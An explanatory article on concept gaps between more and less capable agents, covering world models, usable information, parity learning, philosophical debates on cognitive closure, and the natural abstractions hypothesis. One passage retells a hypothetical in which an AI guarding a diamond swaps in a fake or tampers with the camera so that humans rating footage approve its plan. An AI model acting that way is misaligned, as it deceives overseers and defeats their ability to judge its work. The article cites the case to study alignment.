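# Concept gaps between agents of different capability and the natural abstractions hypothesis

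## What is a concept gap, and what does it mean to represent another agent's goal?

A concept gap exists between two agents when one uses a concept that the other lacks. For example, a chess grandmaster uses concepts that a novice doesn't have, and nobody in the year 500 had the concept of a transistor. The gap becomes a practical problem when the first agent has a goal defined in terms of that concept, because the other agent may be unable to say what the goal is or check whether anyone has reached it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, study this problem because AI systems may come to model the world better than their users do. The problem also arises between an expert and a novice, or between a large model and a small one. The natural abstractions hypothesis is that a wide range of learners in the same world come to use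 approximately the same concepts. It is a leading reason to think that concept gaps may be small.

### Agents, world models and capability

An agent is a system that models its surroundings and acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Its capability is how well it predicts and achieves outcomes, given its data, memory and computing power. Its world model is whatever it uses to predict what will happen next, and what would happen if it acted differently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", and adds that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

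*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines world models, goals and capability formally. An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A world model is a set of estimates of those probabilities with bounded error. A goal is a set of states to reach. Goals can form chains, and a goal of depth n has n sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. The paper measures capability by the greatest depth n that an agent can handle and its failure rate δ. An agent with n = 20 and δ = 0.1 is at least 90 per cent as likely as the best possible agent to achieve any given goal with up to 20 sub-goals.

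They proved that the choices of such an agent, across enough different goals, determine a world model whose error is at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))) for a transition with probability P. If n = 51 and the agent always performs optimally (δ = 0), the bound is 0.1 for a transition with probability 0.5 and about 0.02 for one with probability 0.01. The second bound is twice the transition's probability, so the agent could treat the rare transition as impossible and still count as capable. A more capable agent therefore needs a more accurate world model, while a weaker agent can use a sparse one that omits rare transitions.

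The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world at every step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), from Dovetail Research, relaxes that assumption and also lets the agent act partly at random, but the recovered model is less accurate. Concepts matter to the separate question of how an agent divides the world into states.

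### Observables, latents and concepts

An observable is a quantity that an agent can measure directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines observables relative to an agent and a decision. They are the variables the agent has immediate access to when it decides, and every other variable is latent. In the paper's example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine is latent for this system, but the system can guess at it from the measurements it affects.

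Statisticians usually define a latent variable, or latent, more narrowly as a quantity that a model infers to explain observations. The difference matters for concept gaps because a person who has never heard of bacteria has no quantity in their model for a strain of bacteria. The strain is therefore not a latent in that model, even though it is latent in the wide sense of existing unobserved.

Even a ball in plain view is a latent, as *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a 2026 introduction to the subject, explains. The agent receives a stream of visual and tactile data and infers a single object from it. The concept of balls in general is a step further from the data. It is a set of expectations, such as that the thing will fly through the air as a unit and then bounce. A concept, in this sense, is a summary that keeps some information about the world and discards the rest, and that an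 agent uses to predict or to choose. The agent's ontology is the set of concepts from which it builds its model of the world. Whether a machine "has concepts" in a fuller sense that involves understanding is disputed, and *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes that people have asked the same about animals and infants. The definition used here doesn't depend on the answer, since it requires only that the agent use the summary to predict or choose.

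Goals are normally about latents, which are things an agent's world model infers rather than observes directly. Someone who wants Alice to be healthy does not just want her to look healthy, and would not be satisfied by a thermometer stuck at 37 degrees. John Wentworth argued the general point in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about strangers they will never observe, and the same observation can fit very different facts, as when an apparent smile is a grimace. Human goals concern things at the level of trees and other people rather than the finest physical detail, since people had values long before anyone knew of quantum fields.

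An agent's goal is therefore defined in terms of that agent's own ontology. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of an AI system that maximises the number of paperclips, which it can only do if its world model includes paperclips. An agent could in principle have a goal over raw observations, such as keeping a sensor reading high, and another agent with the same sensor could then understand it easily. Understanding another agent's goal becomes difficult when the goal is over latent variables.

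### The bacteria example

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, illustrated mismatched world models with the example of a sick person called Alice. An AI system models the bacteria in her body. A human observer has no concept of bacteria and treats "sick" as a basic condition that people fall into and come out of. The example works for any two agents of unequal capability, so here the agent that models bacteria is a doctor and the other is a neighbour.

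A map c translates the doctor's descriptions of the world into the neighbour's. It takes "strain B is multiplying in Alice's lungs" to "Alice is sick", leaving out the bacteria. To the neighbour, Alice is sick and sicknesses behave unpredictably, so the effects of the bacteria look like noise. Christiano also considers a more extreme case in which the observer lacks even the concept "sick", so the coughing itself looks like noise.

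Some invented numbers show what "noise" amounts to. Suppose that two strains cause the same cough equally often, and that strain A clears up in three days while strain B lasts three weeks. The doctor identifies the strain and predicts the duration exactly. From long records the neighbour can learn that half of all coughs are short and half long, and for a new patient can do no better than toss a coin. Nothing in the neighbour's statistics is wrong. They just lack the quantity that would turn the coin toss into a prediction. (A sharp neighbour might notice that people who catch a long cough from Alice also cough for three weeks, and start to suspect that there are two sicknesses. Gaps can leave traces.)

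If the doctor wants to make strain B extinct, and some people carry it without symptoms, then no statement in the neighbour's ontology is true exactly when the doctor has succeeded. A goal stated in the doctor's terms has an exact equivalent in the neighbour's terms only if, whenever c lumps detailed states together, the goal is met in all of them or in none. "Nobody is coughing" meets this condition, but "strain B is extinct" does not, because the neighbour's ontology does not distinguish healthy carriers from healthy non-carriers. The neighbour can hold a correlate, such as "there are fewer long sicknesses", which will track the doctor's goal well until strain B's survival depends on the symptomless carriers.

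### Why an agent may lack a concept

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, an earlier post in the same 2026 series, lists several reasons minds end up with different concepts, including different surroundings, different senses and poor inference. When agents differ in capability, it helps to separate four causes, because each needs a different remedy.

The simplest cause of a concept gap is missing data or a missing sensor, such as the neighbour's lack of a microscope. The discovery of Neptune, which Friedl and colleagues retell, shows that a missing sensor does not by itself create a gap. Astronomers inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so they had the concept, as a latent in their model, before Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in September 1846. Missing data produces a gap when the indirect traces are too faint or too scattered to suggest the latent.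 Sometimes the data is the wrong kind, and more of it will not help. For example, a thousand more hours of watching people cough may never separate a healthy carrier from a healthy non-carrier.

An agent can also have all the data but lack the concepts needed to interpret it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its LiDAR readings (distances measured by laser) to a human operator. Both have the same readings, but only the drone can turn them into the shapes of objects. The gap is harder to close when one concept presupposes others. Wentworth suggests that the idea of genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's world model, and a modern physicist who arrived in the year 500 with a bag of electronics would struggle to explain how they worked. Given only a microscope, the neighbour would see small moving shapes but have no reason to connect them with coughing,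 and would need to be taught the prerequisite concepts in the right order.

Memory also limits which concepts an agent can represent. Any agent is smaller than the world it models, so it has to treat some different states as the same. An agent with ten bits for describing an infection can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds, however well anyone teaches it. If there are 5,000 strains, some must share a label.

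Computation is the least obvious of the four. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the same data can be random to one observer and structured to another, depending on how much each can compute. Their clearest case is a strong pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a secret key into a long string of digits. Cryptographers conjecture that such programs exist. A simple rule produces every digit, but without the key, no observer with feasible computing power can distinguish the output from true randomness by more than a negligible margin. So the neighbour's "noise" might contain a pattern that the neighbour could never find in practice, even though the records fully determine it. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but set it aside by assuming that all agents make optimal use of their world models. Their results therefore apply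 to gaps in data and in models, but not to gaps in computation.

### What it means to represent a goal

"The neighbour can represent the doctor's goal" could mean several things, and arguments about concept gaps easily slide from one to another.

The least demanding way to represent another agent's goal is to refer to it. The neighbour can refer to strain B as "whatever the doctor is trying to get rid of". Such a phrase is a pointer, which picks something out without supplying the concept.

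Prediction also requires working out from the goal what the other agent will do. The University of Basel course page *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* gives an example in which someone looking for lunch sees a Lebanese food truck, checks round the corner, finds a Mexican truck and returns to the Lebanese one. An observer who knows that there might also have been a Korean truck can conclude that the walker was hoping for Korean food. An observer without that concept can say at most that the walker wanted something else. Richens and colleagues point out that planning uses a goal and a world model to produce behaviour, while goal inference uses behaviour and a world model to recover the goal. Both require a world model. The neighbour, having noticed that the doctor gives pills to people with long coughs, can imitate prediction by relying on that pattern, but this fails when the doctor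 treats a man who has no cough.

Judging outcomes by a goal means telling whether a given state of the world satisfies it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond while humans rate its plans by looking at the camera footage it predicts. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, gets a good rating. The humans know what a diamond is but lack access to the facts. The neighbour is worse off, because even with every laboratory result available, the neighbour would not know which one to check.

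Finally, an agent can pursue the goal, choosing actions by whether they advance it. The neighbour can serve the goal by handing out the doctor's pills, but has no basis for choosing a substitute if the pills run out.

An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. A rival who wants strain B to survive can predict the doctor's actions and judge the doctor's success without pursuing the goal, and an obedient assistant may serve the goal for years without being able to judge whether it has been achieved. So a claim that a weaker agent "can represent" a stronger agent's goal is incomplete unless it specifies which ability is meant and whether that ability holds up in new situations.

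### Strong representing weak, and weak representing strong

Most of the alignment literature concerns a stronger agent that has to represent a weaker agent's goals. The Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge as learning to map an AI system's model of the world onto a human's. There is often a function that maps the stronger agent's model onto the weaker agent's concepts. Christiano and colleagues note that if the AI system records what is at every point in space, it can compute whether the diamond is "inside the SmartVault" or "out of the country" by looking up its location. The doctor can likewise compute "sick" from the strain.

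A more capable agent may still fail to represent a weaker agent's concept. The concept may correspond to nothing real, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Or the stronger agent may never have needed the concept. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules and stable moving patterns appear. An observer with limited computing power has to learn about those patterns to predict the grid, but one with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell without learning about them.

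The main question here is the reverse one, whether the weaker agent can represent the stronger agent's goal. The map c has no inverse, because "Alice is sick" fits either strain, and the neighbour, who has no list of strains, cannot even assign probabilities to them. If the natural abstractions hypothesis is true of agents this unequal, the neighbour would tend to arrive at roughly the doctor's concepts after enough contact with the same world, and the gap would exist mostly because the neighbour has had too little time and data. If it is false of them, the two could agree on every prediction about what they both observe and still build their models from quite different latents, a possibility that *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine. The neighbour might then never come to represent the doctor's goal in the doctor's own terms.

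## Could a weaker agent be unable to form a stronger agent's concepts?

An agent that lacks a concept today may acquire it later, from more data or from a teacher. Some philosophers hold that a given kind of mind can never acquire certain concepts. Others reply that the idea of a completely alien set of concepts makes no sense, or that any mind with a general ability to reason can understand whatever another mind understands. Computer science helps with this dispute because it distinguishes what an agent can compute in principle from what it can compute with limited resources. It also provides cases where researchers can work out the resources needed to find a concept.

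### Nagel and McGinn on permanent limits

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that the world may have features that humans can never conceive. He imagined people whose mental age stays at nine for life, and who therefore cannot conceive of some real things that other adults can. He then imagined beings as far above him as he is above these people, who might conceive of things that he cannot. A review of the book in the New York Review of Books compared humans to dogs, which cannot understand calculus, and said that perhaps humans cannot grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics. Nagel still held his view decades later. The Marginalian (2012) quotes him as writing that the truth may be beyond human reach because of "our intrinsic cognitive limitations", not merely because of humanity's present stage of development.

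Nagel's analogy gives good reason to doubt that only what humans can conceive exists, but much less reason to think that any particular gap is permanent. A reader who wrote to the website AskPhilosophers objected that nine-year-olds are clever and may only lack the time and information to understand Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. The reader asked what would happen if someone kept a nine-year-old's brain forever but went on learning and had a teacher to explain the equations. The analogy does not settle this, because it does not specify what the younger brain lacks. If it lacks working memory, pencil and paper might make up for it.

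Colin McGinn defined this kind of limit in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. This does not make the property any less real. A monkey may grasp properties that a rat cannot, and people grasp the property of being an electron, which a monkey presumably cannot.

Inference can make up for a missing sensor, as it did with Neptune, but McGinn's closure is different. He describes a "Humean" mind that could not make this kind of inference, named after David Hume, who held that all ideas are copies of sense impressions. Such a mind cannot posit latents for things it never perceives, so it would never form the concept of an atom, however much data it received. It may still notice that something needs explaining, and McGinn expects that an enquiring mind of this type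 would feel permanently puzzled by the physical world. A weaker agent could therefore know that it lacks a concept and still be unable to form it.

The Humean mind shows that a permanent gap is at least coherent, since a fixed procedure for forming concepts may be unable to produce some concepts. McGinn further claims that humans have such a gap and cannot form a concept of whatever property of the brain accounts for consciousness. He argues that introspection reveals conscious states but not how they depend on the brain. He adds that people cannot form concepts of kinds of experience they have never had. Someone blind from birth lacks the concept of seeing red, and no human has the concept of what echolocation is like for a bat. A full theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences would seem to supply that concept, so McGinn doubts that humans could grasp the theory. He concedes that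 the long failure to explain how the brain produces consciousness is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn must show that humans cannot even represent the true theory, and that difficulty in grasping an answer does not show this. A physicist can write down a theory and calculate correct predictions from it without being able to picture it. This matters for concept gaps in general, because an agent can judge outcomes or choose actions using a formula it finds baffling.

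### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can make sense of a set of concepts wholly unlike their own. He treats a conceptual scheme as a language, or as a group of languages that can be translated into one another. A wholly alien scheme would be a language that can't be translated into ours, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell that its speakers were using a language. An interpreter who treats a noise as an assertion has to attribute detailed beliefs and intentions to the speaker, which is hardly possible without translating some of the speaker's words.

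Davidson rejects the idea that a language is anything that fits the evidence of the senses, whether or not others can translate it. He argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He thinks that people have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth. The theory must yield, for every sentence of the language, a statement like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". If the language is foreign, the second half of the statement has to be a translation.

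Davidson considers an objection that applies to agents of graded ability. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but English speakers cannot translate Plutonian. A long enough chain of small differences might then lead to a language whose concepts are altogether alien. Davidson asks in reply how the English speakers could know that the Saturnian was translating anything. They would have only their own translation of the Saturnian's claim to be doing so, and they might come to doubt it. This shows that the English speakers would lack proof, but the Saturnian might still be translating correctly. Nagel objected that arguments of this type make what exists depend on what someone can interpret, which "cuts the world down to size", a phrase reported in JewAge's *Thomas Nagel Biography*.

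Davidson may be right about total failure of translation, but he allows partial failure. One language may have a simple predicate with no match in another, and people can describe the mismatch because so much else translates. One missing concept is enough to cause trouble if another agent's goal depends on it. Davidson also says in passing that he will "neglect possible asymmetries", and a difference in capability is one such asymmetry. The doctor, for instance, can translate the neighbour's remarks and state which distinction the neighbour lacks.

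Davidson's account of interpretation also suggests how a weaker interpreter would go wrong. His general rule, which he calls charity, is to translate a speaker's words so that the speaker is right as often as possible, judged by the interpreter's own beliefs. For example, if a friend with good eyesight calls a passing ketch a yawl (both are two-masted sailing boats), the friend probably uses the word differently. A neighbour who followed this rule might translate the doctor's "strain B" as "long sickness" and treat the doctor's remarks about healthy carriers as mistakes.

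### Deutsch and computational universality

The physicist David Deutsch takes nearly the opposite view to McGinn. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that any being can understand. Other minds might have more speed and memory, but people can add both with technology. Deutsch puts the idea that some explanations could never be understood by people on a par with belief in the supernatural.

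He draws on the universality of computation, which means that a general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. The length of the shortest program that produces a given string depends on the machine, but Finzi and colleagues restate the standard result that the lengths for any two universal machines differ by at most a constant, whatever the string. The constant covers the length of a translator that lets one machine run programs written for the other. If a concept is a procedure for sorting states of the world, then every universal agent can carry out that procedure, whichever agent first devised it. This is a serious argument against absolute gaps between universal agents.

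However, universality assumes unlimited time and memory, and no physical agent has either. The translator alone may be too big for a small agent's memory, and a procedure that takes a thousand years is no use to someone who has to judge a plan within a week. An agent can also run a procedure without having the concept. A clerk who worked through a chess program by hand would make strong moves without learning why they were strong.

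Universality also applies only to programs that an agent already has, and doesn't explain how the agent would find the right one. Deutsch argues that people find explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, and that no explanation is permanently out of reach of this process. He may be right, but his argument puts no limit on how long the search will take.

### Information that a limited agent can use

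The standard measure of information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, ignores the observer's computing power. The mutual information between two quantities X and Y is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for an observer who can do any calculation. No calculation on X can increase this amount, a result known as the data processing inequality.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited observer with one that must choose its predictions from a fixed set of rules, V. The set might contain all linear formulas, or all programs that finish within a second. A rule f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible outcome y. The observer's remaining uncertainty, H_V(Y|X), is the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any rule in V can reach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the observer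 has to predict without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, the observer's best predictions may be worse but can't be better.

Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. Encrypting a text takes no information away from an observer with unlimited computing power, which can always undo the encryption. For a human reader, or a program that processes ordinary language, the encrypted text contains almost no usable information about its subject, and decrypting it creates some. Processing cannot increase Shannon information because an unlimited observer could already have done the processing itself. A limited observer gains usable information when someone else does processing that is beyond its own ability.

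Usable information also depends on direction. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but the product gives a limited observer very little help in finding the primes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies the same framework, adds that the usable information in a single input can be negative, meaning that a model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. A weaker agent may therefore do worse on a particular case after receiving a true report about it.

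Finzi and colleagues (2026) divide what a limited observer gets from data into two parts. They consider all programs that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the data, and pick the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected length of the data when encoded with it. The program's length is the data's "epiplexity", and the expected length of the encoded data is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer with that time limit could put into its model, and this structure would include the observer's concepts. Time-bounded entropy measures what looks like noise to that observer.

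They estimated both parts by training language models on the output of cellular automata, which are rows of on-off cells that update by a fixed rule. The rules are about equally short, but the models learned rule 15 almost at once, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as they received more computing power, building up a large amount of structure. A short rule can therefore generate data that only a long model can predict well.

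An experiment with chess games came closer to comparing weak and strong learners. In one format, each record listed the moves and then the final board. In the other, the final board came first, which is harder because the model has to infer the moves from it. Models trained with a large amount of compute extracted more structure from the harder format. With little compute the difference disappeared, and Finzi and colleagues suggest that those models had learned only surface statistics common to both formats. If that is right, the amount of compute alone determined which models formed a richer picture of the board. Finzi and colleagues generally expect more compute to reveal more structure and leave less of the data looking like noise, with exceptions such as the Game of Life, where enough compute makes some concepts unnecessary.

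*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn a great deal from the simulations if it has to discover how crises unfold. Also giving it the simulator's code can greatly reduce the structure left to learn. So the difficulty of a concept depends on whether the agent must discover it or is given it.

### Finding a parity and using one

A small example quantifies this difference. Suppose someone secretly chooses ten of the 100 positions in a string of random bits, then labels each such string 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The concept is the parity of those ten bits. An agent that sees labelled strings has to work out which of about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets of ten positions was chosen.

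A few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the right set. Specifying one of 17 trillion sets takes about 44 bits, and each label supplies at most one bit, so at least 44 examples are needed. A wrong set gives the right label for a random string half the time, so after 60 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits them all is below one in 10,000.

Finding the set is the hard part, because a nearly correct guess is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so a guess with nine of the ten positions right predicts the label no better than a coin toss. An agent therefore cannot start with a rough version of the concept and improve it by checking its accuracy.

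Linear algebra avoids the search. Each position gets an unknown that equals 1 if the position counts and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives an equation in which the unknowns at the positions where the string has a 1 add up to the label, with even sums counting as 0 and odd sums as 1. Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations together to cancel unknowns, solves the system. According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), about n + 1 random examples and (n + 1)² bits of memory are enough for strings of n bits, which here means 101 examples and about 10,200 bits. Ten more examples make a unique solution almost certain, and a computer can find it in about a million elementary steps.

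An agent that learns from statistics finds this much harder. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman describe a learner that never sees individual examples. It can ask only how often some property holds, such as "the first bit is 1 and the label is 1", and it receives an approximate answer. Each answer can rule out only a few of the candidate sets, because almost all of them predict the same result. Barak and colleagues report that the number of queries must grow at least as fast as n^k, where n is the total number of positions and k is the number that count. This bound doesn't give an exact figure for ten positions out of 100, but the 17 trillion candidate sets indicate the scale.

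The result matters for neural networks because they are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its error. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) explains that noisy versions of gradient descent fit this statistical framework. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on small parity problems, with up to 30 bits and four positions that counted. The networks found the parities in a number of steps near the theoretical lower limit, usually after a long period with no visible improvement. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proved that one variant of gradient descent matches that limit. At that rate, finding ten positions out of 100 would take far too long in practice, although someone with the same examples and a textbook method could find them in under a second.

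Linear algebra is sensitive to wrong labels, because adding equations together also combines their errors. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a sum of s examples has the right label with probability 1/2 + (1/2)^(s+1), by the formula in Blum and colleagues. For ten examples that is 50.05 per cent, and elimination on 100 unknowns adds up dozens. Barak and colleagues note that computer scientists believe every method needs about n^k steps when the labels are noisy, up to a constant factor in the exponent. If so, a little noise removes most of the stronger agent's advantage, even though the examples still contain enough information to identify the set.

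Too little memory also makes the concept harder to find. Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that any algorithm that learns parities using less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* reports a similar bound for parities that depend on only a few positions.

A forgetful agent can still succeed, though slowly, by holding one candidate set in mind, dropping it at the first wrong prediction and moving on to the next. On average this takes about 17 trillion examples, which is 200 days at a million examples a second or about 550,000 years at one a second.

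If someone tells the agent the ten positions, all of these differences disappear. The agent only has to track whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even, which takes one bit of working memory. The slow searcher and the statistical learner can do this as well as the agent that knows linear algebra. If they can see correctly labelled strings, they can also check the positions instead of trusting the informant, because a wrong set would pass a test on 20 random strings only about once in a million times.

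Discovering a concept means reaching it from data without help, and using it means applying it once the agent has a description. Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, measures use, because it assumes the agent has the best rule in V, the set of rules available to it, and ignores how hard that rule is to find. If V contains only rules that look at nine bits or fewer, the string carries no usable information about its label. If another agent then replaces one of the bits with the parity, the string carries one bit of usable information, although the Shannon information is one bit both before and after. But if V contains rules that look at ten bits, the original string already carries one bit of usable information, even for an observer who doesn't know which rule is right. Epiplexity also assumes the best program within the time limit, though Finzi and colleagues note that one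 could restrict the choice to models that a given network can reach by training.

Much of the evidence for deep concept gaps is about how hard concepts are to discover, not how hard they are to learn once someone else has discovered them. Nobody in the year 500 had the concept of a transistor, but students now learn it in a few lectures. The parity example shows that a concept can be trillions of times harder to discover than to learn.

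Some concepts also take a lot of computation to use. "White can force a win from here" is easy to explain to anyone who knows the rules of chess, but for most positions nobody can work out whether it is true. Other concepts have descriptions that are too long to use. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, stores what it learned in megabytes of numbers. A person with a printout of those numbers would have a complete description of how the program plays, but could not do the arithmetic during a game. A shorter description might exist, but universality does not guarantee one.

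### Which gaps could be absolute

Most of the gaps described here are matters of degree. More examples, a faster processor, a better algorithm or a notebook would shrink them, and no sharp line separates a search that takes 200 days from one that takes 550,000 years. Deutsch's optimism is reasonable for an agent that can keep adding to its resources, at least about concepts that someone has already found and can describe briefly.

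A concept gap can be impossible to close if the agent cannot be changed. A fixed memory limits how many kinds of thing an agent can distinguish, and no teacher can remove that limit. The concept may also lie outside the rules the agent can compute. A network that only adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold cannot compute the parity of even two bits, so telling it the two positions would not help. McGinn's Humean mind has the same type of limit. Whether human minds have such a limit for consciousness is still disputed, and McGinn's argument from bat experience does not apply to concepts that an agent can use by following a procedure.

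Humans with writing and computers are hardly fixed agents, since they have repeatedly extended their memory and methods. A neural network with fixed weights and no outside memory is closer to one. A time limit can also make a person more like a fixed agent, because someone with an hour to judge a plan can use only the concepts they can learn and apply in that hour.

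## What does the natural abstractions hypothesis claim, and who disputes it?

John Wentworth developed the natural abstractions hypothesis in a series of online posts that began in 2020. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides it into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a low-dimensional summary (one made up of only a few numbers) contains all the information relevant to distant parts of the world. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of other learners come to use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth thought experiments should test abstractability and human-compatibility, and he hoped to prove theorems about convergence.

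Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separated the claim about learners from the mathematics Wentworth used to describe what they learn. They named the mathematical part the Redundant Information Hypothesis. In it, natural abstractions are information that many parts of the world carry at once, so an observer who lost any one part could still recover the information from the others. They split the claim about learners into smaller ones: most learners acquire subsets of the same abstractions, these abstractions form a roughly discrete set, sufficiently general learners can acquire the same ones, and humans and machine learning models both use them.

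The word "subsets" matters when agents differ in capability. In the bacteria example, "strain B" briefly summarizes a very complicated arrangement of molecules, and which strain it is still matters weeks later and in other people's houses. The concept is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, although the neighbour doesn't have it. An early critic of the hypothesis made a similar point about zero, which some ancient cultures lacked and which now seems as natural as any concept. A superintelligent system might likewise have natural concepts that nobody has yet thought of. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if large concept gaps exist, because it implies only that a weaker agent could close them by becoming more capable.

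### Why most detail stops mattering at a distance

The usual example is a gas in a sealed box. A litre of air has more than 10^22 molecules, and a full description would list the position and velocity of each one. Nobody can measure these exactly, and collisions magnify any error. If each collision doubled the error, an uncertainty of one nanometre would exceed ten centimetres after 27 collisions, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. These measurements soon become useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box don't change, and together they fix the temperature and pressure. Someone across the room who wants to know whether the box will burn a hand or push out a piston needs only these few numbers.

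Random disturbances have a similar effect between objects. An electrical engineer can describe a resistor by a single number, its resistance, because noise in the wires and the air hides the motions of its molecules from the rest of the circuit. Wentworth also uses the history of science as evidence. The speed of a sled on a slope might have depended on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but controlling about a dozen is enough to get a consistent speed. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. This is good evidence that the world has short summaries, but weaker evidence that different learners converge on them, because all the scientists were human.

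Wentworth put part of this reasoning into mathematical form in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Imagine the box of gas inside a series of nested shells of air. What happens in the box can affect the outside only through each shell in turn. A shell can lose information about the box but cannot add any, so the amount of information never rises from one shell to the next. Since it can't fall below zero, it must eventually level off. The theorem is that, in the limit of infinitely many shells, quantities that are the same from each shell to the next carry all the surviving information. As Wentworth restated it in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), only quantities conserved over long distances carry long-range interactions.

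Suppose each shell passes on a one-bit message and has a 1 per cent chance of flipping it. After n shells the message is correct with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.98^n. That is 68 per cent after 50 shells and 50.002 per cent after 500, by which point almost all the information has been lost. A quantity that every shell copied exactly would arrive intact however many shells there were.

The theorem does not show that the surviving information is small. If every shell copied the full state of the gas perfectly, the theorem would still hold and nothing would be lost. The argument for low-dimensional summaries therefore depends on chaos and noise in the physical world. Wentworth later conceded that he had treated conserved quantities as always low-dimensional, and that this is arguably not true in general.

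The theorem also describes only the limit, whereas agents use concepts at ordinary distances. An observer ten shells out would still receive the correct bit 91 per cent of the time. An agent with better instruments, or one that acts sooner, can therefore use details that other agents have lost. A doctor with a microscope is in effect closer to the infection than the neighbour is. Wentworth's later work on natural latents is partly an attempt to deal with finite cases. Natural latents are quantities that explain all the dependence between parts of the world and can be worked out from each part.

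Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would find the natural abstractions in any environment so researchers could compare them with human concepts. Two years later, Chan and his co-authors were worried that nobody had yet run a major test of the hypothesis. Wentworth and a colleague had tried and failed to compute the abstractions in Conway's Game of Life, although a narrower version of the calculation had worked on an image-generating network.

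### Does the answer depend on how one describes the world?

Chan and colleagues objected that Wentworth's definitions depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two thermometers in a room always agree. A description that lists both readings contains the temperature twice, so the temperature counts as redundant information. Another description could list the first reading and the difference between the two, which is always zero. The temperature then can't be recovered if the first number is lost, so it is no longer redundant, even though each description can be worked out from the other. The problem arises when a new description mixes several variables together. Converting a single reading from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect redundancy.

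Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred set of variables. Physical influences pass from each small region of space to its neighbours, so the natural variables each describe one region. He saw no sense in using variables that mix the states of five distant places, and an agent's senses would not normally provide such mixtures. Physicists who try to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction face a similar problem, and several also rely on locality in space.

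The critics were not convinced by the appeal to locality. Physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass, which depends on every particle, and by each particle's distance from that centre. Many small changes of description in overlapping regions can also add up to one that involves the whole system. Locality also gives less help with a system that learns from text, because its input is never a region of space.

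Even in physics, where locality is a strong guide, the choice of summary may depend on the observer. *An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality* makes this argument about temperature. To derive the laws of heat from the motions of molecules, physicists have to assume that the universe began in a highly ordered state. They also have to choose which microscopic states to group together (coarse-graining), and different observers could group them differently. The essay concludes that current AI systems are converging on a picture of the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories".

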